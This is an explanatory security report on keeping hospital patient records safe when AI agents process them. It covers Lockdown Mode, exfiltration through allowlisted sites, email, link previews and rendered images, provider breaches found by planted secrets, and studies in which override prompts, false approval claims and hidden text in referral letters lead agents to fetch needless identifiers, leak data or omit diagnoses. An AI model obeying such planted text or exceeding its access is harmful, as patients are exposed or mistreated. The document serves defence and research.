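Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that combines several of these methods. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it on 13 February for business, education and healthcare workspaces. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to small businesses that sign up online.

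The setting doesn't try to detect attacks. It removes or limits features that an attacker could use to send data out, as OpenAI describes.

| Feature | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent mode, which carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code made in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space | Users can't let it connect to the network |
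| File downloads | ChatGPT can't download files to analyse |
| Connected apps | Limits depend on the type of account |

Network isolation would have stopped ShadowLeak, which needed Deep Research to open the attacker's address. An attack like EchoLeak would also be harder to carry out, because it needs an image to load in the answer.

In Lockdown Mode, staff can still upload files and generate images. ChatGPT's memory and conversation sharing also work as before, so a specialist could still share a conversation that contains a patient's record. A separate setting controls whether OpenAI may use conversations to improve its models.

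Lockdown Mode has no effect on network access in Codex. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but the likely reason is that Codex already has its own network controls and programmers often need it to download software. An administrator who puts staff in Lockdown Mode has to check their Codex settings separately.

### Connected apps and who controls the setting

On personal and small-business accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when either would conflict with its protections. In a workspace that an organisation manages, the administrator chooses which apps and actions to allow in Lockdown Mode, and OpenAI ranks their risks to help.

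OpenAI rates any use of an untrusted app as high risk. It gives the same rating to writing through a trusted app if an attacker might be able to see the result, which would include sending email to outside addresses. OpenAI recommends against allowing any of these actions.

OpenAI's ranking has no low-risk group. Reading from a trusted app is medium risk, because the app may supply the sensitive data that an attacker wants. Searching an index of an organisation's documents is also medium risk, even though it can avoid a live request. Writing through a trusted app is medium risk if only trusted people can see the result, but OpenAI considers it riskier than reading. The hospital agent writes in this way when it saves its summary in the record.

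An administrator turns on Lockdown Mode by creating a special role and assigning staff to it. The restrictions still apply to staff who also have a more permissive role. People with personal accounts, however, can turn the setting off for a single chat, and The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reports that turning on Developer Mode switches Lockdown Mode off. The setting protects these users from a deceived model, but an attacker could still persuade them to disable it.

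OpenAI says Lockdown Mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Data might still leak through an app the administrator has allowed, an unforeseen combination of features, or an undiscovered technique.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, wrote that Lockdown Mode "looks really good to me". It removes the agent's means of sending data out, using fixed rules that don't depend on an AI system's judgment. Willison also concluded that if OpenAI needs this setting, ChatGPT's defaults don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

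By default, ChatGPT automatically opens only web addresses that a separate index has already found on the public web, because those are unlikely to contain a user's private data. According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, ChatGPT also checks whether a request would send information from the conversation to another company. If it would, ChatGPT either blocks the request or asks the user to confirm it. Anthropic's 93% approval rate suggests many users would confirm.

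OpenAI designed Lockdown Mode for a small group, such as executives and security teams, and says most people don't need it. But Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, also recommends it to people whose risk comes from "the types of data they work with". A specialist who uses ChatGPT with patients' records fits that description.

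## Which ways out remain when the internet is blocked?

Patient data can still leave a hospital that has blocked its agent's internet access. The agent may send data to a site on the allowlist or write it into an email, and the specialist's computer can send data out when it displays the agent's answer. These leaks usually require an attacker or a careless agent. But unless the model runs on the hospital's machines, the model provider routinely receives every record the agent reads.

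### Approved sites that accept uploads

An allowlist controls which sites an agent can contact, but not whose account on those sites receives the data. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so if an agent is allowed to upload files to GitHub, an attacker may be able to make it send them to the attacker's account.

*Thinking Outside The Box* (Pearl, 2026) demonstrated this on NemoClaw, a closed environment that Nvidia built for the AI agent OpenClaw. NemoClaw's rules are stricter than an ordinary allowlist because they also specify which program may contact each site. Pearl, a researcher at the security company Lasso, ran two attacks. In both, the user asked for a small software project and the agent installed code that an attacker had published. One attack sent a file of login details and keys to GitHub, which NemoClaw's default rules allowed. The other sent the agent's recent commands to the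 chat service Discord every few minutes.

Neither the GitHub attack nor the Discord attack broke a rule. OpenClaw recognised the GitHub attack as malicious only after the file had left, and it missed the Discord attack altogether. Blocking only GitHub or only Discord wouldn't have helped much, since an attacker could switch to the other.

NemoClaw was an early test version, and Pearl had to change four settings to get everything working, including the rule for Discord. Nvidia replied that the attacks fell outside its programme for reporting security flaws, and that NemoClaw is meant to limit the effects of prompt injection. A hospital could get a similar answer from its supplier if data leaves through a site the hospital approved.

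The simplest fix is to shorten the list of allowed connections. Underhill (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Research Highlights AI Sandbox Exfiltration Risks*, recommends allowing only the connections and programs the agent's work requires, and giving it keys that expire quickly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Allowing a site that only publishes information is much safer than allowing one that stores what visitors send.

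Pearl also proposes checking data as it leaves, according to TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026). Software would track the sensitive files the agent has opened and stop their contents from going to an unfamiliar server. If that check is inconclusive, a second model would compare the outgoing data with the user's original request to judge whether they match. GitHub is a familiar server, so stopping the first of Pearl's attacks would probably depend on the second model. That model can make mistakes too, so it is a useful addition to a short allowlist but a poor replacement for one. Lasso also sells protection for AI agents.

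The danger to medical records depends almost entirely on which sites are on the allowlist. If the hospital approves only the drug regulator's site, an attacker who tricks the agent into sending HIV results there would still have to get them out of the regulator's systems. If the list includes a file-storage or chat service, the attacker could receive whole records through it. A closed environment with a loose allowlist is still better than none, because hijacking an unprotected agent can give an attacker the whole computer, according to TechTalks.

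### Mail, calendars and shared files

An agent with no web access can still send data out by email. It can also put a page of text in a calendar invitation to an outside address, or share an entire file with an outsider. The mail or file service sends the data from its own servers, so blocking the web on the agent's machine does not stop these transfers.

PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* lists 20 flaws that the company found in AI products between December 2023 and August 2026. One, from May 2026, let an attacker take data from Microsoft's file-storage services and its chat service, Teams. PromptArmor traced the flaw to the approval controls on the tools that send email and Teams messages.

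Data can escape even if the agent writes only to colleagues. Many chat services automatically fetch posted links to show a preview of the page. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* describes how PromptArmor used this against agents. An attacker tricks the agent into posting a link with private data in the address, and the chat service's server sends that data to the attacker when it requests the page, without anyone clicking the link. Teams with agents built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio was vulnerable, as was Slack with certain bots, but some other combinations of agent and chat service were safe. Switching off previews for the agent's messages prevents this leak.

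The hospital can use software outside the model to restrict whom the agent can email. The agent could save drafts for a person to send, or write only to addresses inside the hospital. These restrictions are consistent with OpenAI's advice on Lockdown Mode, which rates sending email to outsiders as high risk. Asking the specialist to approve each message is a weaker safeguard, and half of the 20 flaws on PromptArmor's list involved faulty approval controls.

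Email is probably the most serious path an attacker can use, because one message can carry a complete record with its attachments and look like ordinary business. Guo and colleagues' office tests showed that email is also risky without an attacker. The agent that prepares the specialist's summary does not need to send email, so the hospital can leave out the email tool.

### The screen that displays the answer

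The application that displays the agent's answer can send data out by loading an outside image, as happened in EchoLeak. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this. PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* reports that the desktop application of Ollama, a program for running models on a user's own computer, treated web code in the model's answer as part of a web page. Hidden text in a website or file could therefore get the model to write code that made the application contact an attacker's server. An attacker could also cover the whole window with a fake page asking for a password, which remained after the user restarted the program. A separate weakness in Ollama's web search tool let an attacker take data from documents the user had uploaded.

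PromptArmor reported the flaws to Ollama in December 2025, followed up four times without an answer, and published them in May 2026. A hospital that uses the application should find out whether its version still has them.

Wherever the model runs, the application can prevent this leak by displaying the answer as plain text, removing any web code from it, or forbidding the page from making outside requests.

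Nine of the 20 flaws on PromptArmor's list came at least partly from the application that displayed the agent's output. PromptArmor chose the cases from its own research and sells a service that monitors AI products, so the list can't be used to estimate how common such flaws are. But however common they are, an application that loads an attacker's image will do so wherever the model runs.

Programmers often read an agent's text in logs to find out why something went wrong. PromptArmor found that OpenAI's log page for developers loaded images from a model's answers, even when the developers had blocked images in their own application. OpenAI closed PromptArmor's report as "Not applicable". A hospital therefore has to block outside images in its log viewer as well as in its records software.

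This path is a serious risk for medical records because the text on the screen may include diagnoses, test results and the patient's name. An attacker must first get hidden instructions to the agent, but blocking outside content takes little effort, so a hospital has little reason to leave the path open.

### The model provider

Blocking the agent's tools doesn't close the connection to an outside model provider, so the warfarin patient's record is still sent there several times while the agent prepares one summary. The company that sells the agent may also pass requests to another company that runs the model. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reports that a security incident at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other businesses, exposed some users' AI chats from Notion, a program for notes and documents. To judge this risk, a hospital would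 have to know which other companies its supplier relies on, and which companies those rely on in turn.

The industrial security company Dragos ran the largest public test of what happens to data at these companies. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how Dragos researchers planted traceable secrets in about two million prompts, the texts that customers send to a model. They sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys for empty Amazon cloud accounts. If anyone opened a link or tried a key, the researchers knew that a person or program had read that prompt and which service had received it.

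The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had broken into three companies that run models, the earliest in mid-July, and that none of the three knew until Dragos told them. At one company, an attacker stole every test request that arrived during a few short periods in late October. The company had rejected some of these requests before a model processed them, which suggests that the attacker was copying them as they arrived.

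Some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention setting, which can't stop an attacker from copying requests as they arrive. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which the providers handled alongside the test prompts.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one marketplace for cheap access to AI models, sellers logged the prompts that customers sent through them. One seller, apparently an individual using home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them. At least one planted key reached the marketplace through another service that forwarded some of its traffic there without telling customers.

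A Chinese AI lab, which Moore did not name, opened links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two thirds of the prompts marked for no data collection or zero retention. Prompts sent to some US companies that host the lab's models also reached the lab. Somebody had evidently kept one of the prompts, because its planted link appeared in a workplace chat 24 days after the researchers sent it. People in Beijing and Shanghai opened that link on six devices.

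### How the companies responded

OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies that run models, responded on 22 November. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), it announced that it had removed three providers and notified every customer who might be affected. It also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's access point for a particular model), in some cases as a precaution. OpenRouter said the research showed no breach of its own systems, and it is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing its providers.

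Two days later, the Chinese AI company MiniMax published an explanation. According to anoni.net's *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a Chinese-language news summary, MiniMax's security monitoring had copied web addresses from some forwarded requests, including requests marked for zero retention, and automatically visited some of those addresses. MiniMax said it had switched the monitoring off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. It said that, apart from those visits, it had found no disclosure of prompts or answers to outsiders in the requests it checked. Because software can open links automatically, an opened link is weaker evidence that a person read the prompt than an attempt to log in with a planted key.

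Together AI, another company that runs models, traced its leak to its own coding agent. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the agent published a key in a public code repository. An intruder used the key to download samples of customers' prompts that Together had kept for software testing, and the samples included five planted secrets. Customers' data was at risk because the company had kept copies, which a working zero-retention setting is meant to prevent.

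### How much this matters for medical records

Dragos planted login keys, not medical records, and did not name the three companies that attackers had broken into. Its results don't show how likely a hospital's own provider is to have an intruder. The method also detects thieves only when they try a planted key, so it would miss one who only read a patient's diagnosis.

A hospital can avoid resellers by buying directly from the company that runs the model, but an intruder could still break into that company's systems, even if it has signed a business associate agreement (BAA). An agent that summarises 40 patients' records a day would send about 3,600 records through its provider in 90 days, and an intruder who went undetected for that long could copy all of them. In a well-configured system, no other path exposes as much data without someone tricking the agent.

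Running the model locally removes this exposure. Dragos's cheapest example of a ready-made computer costs $6,950, according to anoni.net, though a busy hospital would probably need much more. Dragos thinks self-hosting suits most teams only for their most sensitive work, and medical records surely qualify.

A hospital that runs its own model has to secure the software too. In November 2026, an intruder broke into the systems of the provider NEAR AI through a flaw in SGLang, a free program for running models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have seen users' requests on one server, even in the company's confidential mode. If a hospital ran SGLang on its own machines, its staff would have to install the fix themselves.

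A hospital that can't run a model locally can still send less data to the model's provider. For example, a specialist's summary for a patient on warfarin needs her medicines and recent blood tests, but probably not her home address or a counselling note from ten years ago. Software can remove those details before the agent reads the record, so an intruder at the provider can't copy them.

### Mistakes in the settings

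ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that small operational mistakes in 2026 gave OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents internet access in test environments that were supposed to be closed. Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of these cases. A hospital with a much smaller security team can easily make similar mistakes.

A setting can also work correctly but cover less than an administrator expects. PromptArmor's list includes an August 2026 flaw in products by Atlassian, which makes project and document management software. An attacker could take data even though the customer had applied an organisation-wide control on web search, because a separate tool could still fetch web addresses and the chat window could still load images.

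Supporting services also need checking, because a machine that can't open websites may still be able to send site-name lookups to an outside service, and those lookups can carry data.

A mistake in the network block exposes far fewer medical records if the agent can open only one patient's record at a time.

### What a hospital can check

A hospital can begin by listing every recipient of data from the agent. For the agent that summarises the warfarin patient's record, the list might look like this.

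| Recipient | What could reach it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider and its subcontractors | Everything the agent reads | Which companies handle the requests, and whether a contract covers each one |
| Drug regulator's site | The drug search | Whether the search tool accepts only drug names |
| Mail, calendar, chat and file services | Anything the agent writes or shares | Whom the agent can write to, and whether link previews are off |
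| Specialist's computer | The summary | Whether the records software loads outside images |
| Log viewer | Possibly the agent's whole context | Who can open it, and whether it loads outside images |

The hospital needs to test each path out separately, using a made-up patient's data. An agent whose machine can't open a website may still be able to email a stranger. Staff should repeat the tests after every software update, because an update can add a tool or change a default setting.

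Dragos also recommends that developers plant traceable secrets in what they send to AI companies. A hospital could put one in a made-up record and treat any use of the secret as a security incident. An unused secret is only weak evidence that nobody has read the record.

The gateway should log every request, whether it refuses or allows it. The hospital agent needs only one outside site, so the hospital should investigate even one refused request to an unknown server, especially if the agent had just read a letter from outside. Logging allowed requests matters because Pearl's attacks on NemoClaw used only permitted connections, so a log of refusals alone might not have shown the theft.

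An empty log of refusals can mean that the agent never tried to contact a forbidden site, or that its requests are bypassing the gateway. Staff can check by scheduling a harmless request to a forbidden site every day. If the log doesn't show that request as refused, the block or the logging isn't working properly.

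## What can still go wrong inside a closed system?

An agent without internet access can still open records it doesn't need, show them to the wrong person inside the hospital, or write an inaccurate summary. Network isolation doesn't prevent these failures because none of them requires data to leave the system.

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort attacks on a healthcare assistant by the attacker's goal, which can be to interfere with treatment, leak records, or cut off access to records and advice. Network isolation mainly protects against leaks. An attacker who wants a patient to get the wrong treatment only has to get text into the system, for example in a referral letter.

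### Lookups that a task doesn't need

Readers can't tell from a summary which records the agent opened to write it. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often medical agents fetch identifying details for no good reason. It calls a lookup silent if none of those details appear in the final answer.

The researchers generated 100 synthetic patients with made-up names, phone numbers, social security numbers and other identifiers that a program could easily spot in an answer. Each agent had three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers, and the third returned the identifiers. Five of the nine tasks were clinical questions, such as checking for a drug interaction, which the agent could answer without knowing who the patient was. The other four, such as confirming a phone number, needed the identifiers.

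The agents worked under four levels of written restriction:

1. an instruction to gather all available information with every tool;
2. no instruction about privacy;
3. an instruction to access identifying data only when strictly necessary;
4. a formal policy, based on HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, that named the identifier tool as restricted.

The researchers also phrased the requests in seven ways. One was plain. Three others claimed that the user was a senior auditor, demanded a particular data format, or declared an emergency. The last three told the agent to ignore privacy rules, told it to open the full record first, or falsely claimed that somebody had already approved every lookup. The researchers ran the whole test on three of the five models with five sets of wording, for a total of 374,000 trials.

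The table covers the five clinical questions, where every identifier lookup was unnecessary.

| Model | Trials with an unnecessary lookup, levels 2 to 4 | Trials with a silent lookup, level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 2.2% |

Claude Opus 4.8 made no unnecessary lookups, even when told to gather everything. GPT-5.5 made them in 20.9% of trials under that instruction, in 0.5% with no privacy instruction, and in none under the two strictest privacy instructions. That 20.9% rate therefore reflects an agent obeying a bad instruction. A hospital could cause the same problem by telling its agent to check the whole record before answering.

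The other three models still made some unnecessary lookups under the formal policy. All the silent lookups followed requests that tried to override the rules, and most followed the false claim of approval. Across levels 2 to 4, that claim led these models to fetch identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. A curious employee could type the same claim into a hospital's agent.

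Checking the final answers would have missed many of these lookups. Under the formal policy, between 48% and 93% of the three models' unnecessary lookups left no identifier in the answer. A good answer about kidney function wouldn't mention a passport number, so it reads the same whether or not the agent fetched one. To catch such lookups, the hospital has to check the log of what the agent opened.

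The extra lookups didn't clearly improve the answers either. But they add to the data a hospital could lose, because they put identifiers in the agent's context and, if the model runs on a provider's servers, send them there too.

### A check before each lookup

Software can stop an unnecessary lookup by pausing the agent's request for identifiers and checking whether the task needs them. Lee and colleagues tried three such checks on 5,188 lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy. None of the checks had access to the identifiers.

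| Who decides | Unnecessary lookups allowed | Needed lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own requests | 12 of 1,356 | 48 of 3,832 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 1,356 | 22 of 3,832 |
| A fixed rule for each type of task | 0 of 1,356 | 0 of 3,832 |

Without a check, DeepSeek made a silent lookup in 3.72% of these trials. DeepSeek's own check reduced that to 0.02%, and the other two checks reduced it to zero. These are best-case results, because the researchers gave each check the same criterion they had used to decide which tasks needed identifiers. The fixed rule was certain to be perfect because it used the researchers' labels.

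A fixed rule would suit the agent that summarises the warfarin patient's record, because its task is always the same, so the hospital can leave out the identifier tool. The hospital needs a model to judge requests only when staff can ask for anything in their own words, and if it uses another company's model, that company receives the requests too.

Written restrictions can also stop an agent from doing its job. When told to access identifying data only when strictly necessary (level 3), Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required. An agent that won't open a patient's record to confirm her phone number protects her privacy but leaves the hospital unable to reach her. Whenever a hospital changes the agent's instructions, it should test whether the agent still makes necessary lookups as well as whether it avoids unnecessary ones.

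The comparison between models is rough because Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each went through the test only once, with a single set of wording, and their reasoning settings differed. The pressure was always in the user's request and never in a document, so the results don't show what an agent would open after reading a malicious referral letter. The test also kept identifiers apart from clinical data, whereas a real doctor's note often contains the patient's name. Every lookup concerned the right patient, so the test couldn't show whether an agent would open somebody else's record.

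### Agents that pass records to each other

Some systems divide the work between several agents. One might read the referral, another check the medicines and a third book the appointment. They send each other messages that no patient or doctor normally reads.

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) looks inside such systems and describes a scheduling agent that sent another agent a patient's complete medical record, then returned an appointment confirmation that contained no sensitive data.

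Their test used 1,000 scenarios, a quarter of them in healthcare. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive details, of which the task needed three. Five models worked through the scenarios, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent gave work to the other. The researchers counted a leak whenever a detail outside the permitted set appeared in the final answer, in a message between the agents or in their shared memory, whether or not an outsider got the data.

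| Where the detail appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work among agents reduced leaks in the final answers but increased them across the whole system. Messages between agents leaked most often in healthcare, in 87.1% of runs. In 62.4% of healthcare runs, the agents shared too much internally but the final answer was clean, so a hospital that checked only the answers would have missed the leaks in all of those runs.

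The exact rates are uncertain. Half of the scenarios included an attack, but messages leaked data about as often without one (69.3%). In a separate test of four popular programs for building such systems, also without attacks, the rate was 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference to the attacks, which doesn't fit their own 69.3% rate without them. The models tested are also old, from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their results varied widely. Messages leaked data in 28.1% of runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96.2% with Mistral Large.

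Many privacy filters check only final answers, so they miss leaks inside the system. One such filter removed 98% of the leaks in final answers but none of those in messages or memory. With a similar filter between the agents, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4% in a trial of 120 scenarios. The share of tasks the agents completed also fell, from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents needed details that the filter had removed.

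The hospital could avoid most of this by using one agent for the referral. If it uses several, the agent that books the appointment needs the patient's name and a time, and software can pass it only those details.

### The wrong colleague, or the wrong patient

A hospital might give a whole department one shared agent. Every user may have some right to patient data, but a receptionist has no reason to see a diagnosis that a specialist needs. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tests whether shared systems keep such information from users who have no reason to see it. Its 265 synthetic scenarios include a hospital discharge, for which a coordinator needs to know from a doctor whether the patient is stable, from a physiotherapist whether she can walk, and from a social worker whether she has help at home.

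The systems included recent models such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and all were strongly instructed to protect privacy. When each person had their own agent and the agents talked to each other, between 10% and 34% of the facts a colleague shouldn't see still reached that colleague's agent. In the best arrangement, agents either shared something they shouldn't have or missed a fact the task needed in 79.6% of runs. That failure rate sounds worse than it is, because one minor slip is enough to fail a run.

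GPT-5.6 Sol, working as a single agent, almost never passed on personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it passed on 35.7% of the private details attached to facts the task needed. For example, an agent arranging a meeting has to know that somebody is busy from ten to eleven, but it may also repeat that the reason is a medical appointment. Nearly every useful fact in a medical record has private details like this attached.

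Memory makes this harder to control. Many agents save notes from one task and reuse them in the next, and a shared agent may keep everybody's notes in one store. Suppose the agent saves a note during the specialist's session that a woman from a village of 300 people has antiphospholipid syndrome. A receptionist from the same village later asks the agent to arrange transport for that area, and the agent retrieves the note because it mentions the village.

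When Gupta et al. gave agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol a mix of private and shared memory, the agents found more of the facts they needed. But the share of facts exposed to the wrong colleague rose from 15–28% to 36–50%, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Messages between the agents exposed less, because the agents read from memory what they would otherwise have asked each other.

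If patients can also write to the agent, one patient's details could reach another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment called MemLeak, which traced leaks between synthetic users to a search that covered everyone's notes. Any of three fixes blocked that path: a separate store for each user, a search limited to the user's own notes, or a check on who owned each note before the agent received it.

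Access checks have to cover every way of reading a note. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports a service that correctly identified each agent but, when an agent requested a note by its number, checked only that the agent and the note belonged to the same organisation. In a hospital, an agent in the eye clinic could have read a note from psychiatry. A fix on 31 May 2026 closed the gap, and all 36 attempts at unauthorised access in a later test failed.

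Shared memory can also make answers wrong. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent that answers questions about clinical databases. In one example, a user asks how many patients there were last year and explains that "last year" means the past 12 months. The agent stores that explanation and applies it when another user, who means the calendar year, asks the same question. The second user gets 2 when the right answer is 0.

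Such leftovers changed the agent's results in 60% of runs on one clinical database and 71% on another. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o on pairs of questions chosen because the earlier one was likely to interfere with the later one, so the rates would probably be much lower in ordinary use. Rewriting the notes to remove personal conventions before saving them cut the 71% rate to 33%. On a workplace chat system, it cut the rate from 57% to 6%. The clinical agent's notes also contained program code, which is harder to clean than conversation.

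The hospital agent has little use for memory across patients. Clearing it after each summary would remove both problems.

### A letter that changes the summary

Suppose the referral letter contains hidden text telling the agent to describe the patient's medicines as unchanged and raise no concerns. The agent follows the text, even though it runs on a disconnected machine. Its summary reads well but omits that she has started fluconazole, which strengthens the effect of warfarin and can cause serious bleeding. The specialist therefore doesn't order an extra blood test. The gateway's log is empty because no data has left the hospital.

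Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested an attack much like this one in *What the model knows but does not say*. They planted text in 50 real discharge letters, with identifying details removed, and asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model, to summarise the main illnesses. They disguised the text as a hospital style guide, with instructions to write one short, cheerful paragraph without diagnoses, abnormal results or medicines. In the example they print, the summary should have named a kidney cancer but gave general reassurance instead.

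Two physicians then read a sample of the answers without the original letters. They flagged almost none of the answers with missing illnesses, even though their instructions had described this kind of manipulation, because nothing in an answer shows that a diagnosis has been left out. A specialist who opened the letter would have a much better chance of noticing, but summaries are meant to save specialists from reading everything.

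In another version of the attack, the planted text was an instruction to favour the blood pressure drug nifedipine and present the choice as neutral advice. With one method of planting the text, the model recommended nifedipine in all 50 cases without mentioning any instruction. It never recommended the drug when no text was planted.

Hauke and colleagues also tried to catch these attacks by using a second model to translate the first model's internal activity into words and a third to read the result. This exposed 49 of the 50 cases in which the fake style guide had caused illnesses to be left out, compared with 2 of 50 when only the answers were checked. But it caught only 7 of the 50 cases in which the nifedipine attack had worked every time. The method is slow and needs access to the model's inner workings, so a hospital could use it on an open model it runs itself but not on most commercial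 ones.

Asking several agents to discuss the case doesn't reliably help, because they all read the same letter. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added one misleading passage to medical exam questions. With Llama-3.3-70B, the passage changed a correct answer to the attacker's choice in 52.2% of cases for a single model and 60.9% for a team of agents. With a Qwen model, the figures were 28.7% and 26.8%. Some of the most effective passages gave no instructions and read like a specialist's opinion, so a filter looking for commands would let them through.

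The same models could usually tell that the passage was wrong when asked about it separately. Given the passage and the patient's findings, they rejected it in 84% to 89% of the cases in which it had fooled them. Sakib and colleagues built a defence on this result:

1. A model sorts the record into findings, such as symptoms and test results, and judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations.
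2. It checks whether any judgement supports the system's answer. If none does, the answer stands.
3. Otherwise, it tests each judgement against the findings alone.
4. Software removes the judgements that fail, and the system answers again.

This cut the attack's success rate to 4–7% and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. It did less well on open-ended recommendations, where harmful answers fell from 27–33% to 12–20%. The defence also relies on the findings being true, so if an attacker wrote a false INR result into the letter, the check might treat it as evidence.

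Both studies used fairly small open models, which are probably easier to mislead than the leading commercial ones. A hospital that runs a small model locally takes on that risk even if it blocks the internet.

Part of the remedy is to have ordinary software, rather than the AI, copy the medicines list and the latest blood tests from the record straight into the summary, where text in a letter can't change them. But the hospital's list may not include the fluconazole yet if the family doctor prescribed it, so the specialist also needs to see the visible text of the letter beside the summary.

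## What does an agent lose without the internet?

Without internet access, an AI agent can't look up recent medical news or do jobs on other organisations' websites. Staff have to keep its reference material up to date, and some may turn to AI tools that the hospital hasn't approved. How much an agent loses depends heavily on its task. An agent that summarises records loses very little, but one that deals with insurers could lose most of its usefulness.

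### Questions a model can already answer

Doctors have known for decades that fluconazole strengthens the effect of warfarin, so a current model has almost certainly learned it. The hospital agent could probably do its drug check correctly without internet access.

Web search often adds little to answers to patients' medical questions. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real questions that patients and their families had sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline, using marking criteria written by doctors training as cancer specialists. On 40 questions that called for references, GPT-5 scored 73.8% without web search and 72.8% with it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66.8% without and 63.9% with. Both differences could easily be due to chance, so the test shows neither a benefit from search nor clear harm.

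Searching changed what the answers contained. Asked about clinical trials, one model explained the trial phases correctly with search off but left them out with search on. Zhao and colleagues suggest that web material can "crowd out" a model's existing knowledge. The models also didn't always find good sources. When the criteria required a particular kind of reference, GPT-5 supplied it 83.0% of the time and Gemini 56.0%.

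Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge*, gave a range of weak and strong models a database of medical facts to consult. The models' scores on medical exam questions changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) comes closest to comparing live and stored pages. Models had to find factual errors in medical answers, and they found no more with live Google searches than with a fixed collection of medical texts.

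In one experiment, web search made answers worse. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked four models to estimate statistics, with 25 questions from each dataset. The models did better with search in only 39.8% of comparisons, and in only 25% when the figures came from a large US health survey. Search more than doubled Claude Sonnet's typical error. Estimating survey figures is quite different from advising on a patient's medicines, so this result is a reason for caution about search in general but weak evidence about clinical answers.

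Small models gain more from searching than large ones. In *Look It Up* (2025), which used general questions, search raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 62% and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 80%, relative to their scores without it. The larger models gained less because they could already answer more of the questions without searching. The medical model in *DEEPMED* (2026), which was trained to search the web, beat the model it was built from by an average of 13.92% on two hard tests and 8.13% on five standard ones. Some of that gain may come from the extra training rather than the searching. According to the same paper, an agent with a lot of medical text in its context may also keep checking information it already has instead of reasoning about the case.

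A hospital that runs a small model on its own machines to keep records from a model provider therefore probably loses more by blocking search than one that uses a leading commercial model.

### Facts newer than the model

Developers train a model on text collected before a certain date, so its training data won't include last week's recall of a batch of warfarin tablets or a new measles outbreak in the next town. Every model tested in *Look It Up* scored zero on the fast-changing questions without search.

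Treatment guidelines change more slowly, but an old one can be just as misleading. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from urinary tract cancer. In 2024, a European guideline suggested considering the drug sacituzumab govitecan for some patients whose cancer had spread and worsened despite other treatment. The 2025 edition dropped the suggestion because the drug had lost its US approval for that cancer. A disconnected model that learned only the 2024 version could still recommend the drug and convincingly cite its 27% response rate.

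Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested this difference by inventing medical facts that no model could have learned. Access to a database of those facts raised accuracy from the level of guessing to almost 100%, a gain of 68 to 79 percentage points. The same database did not improve accuracy on facts the models already knew.

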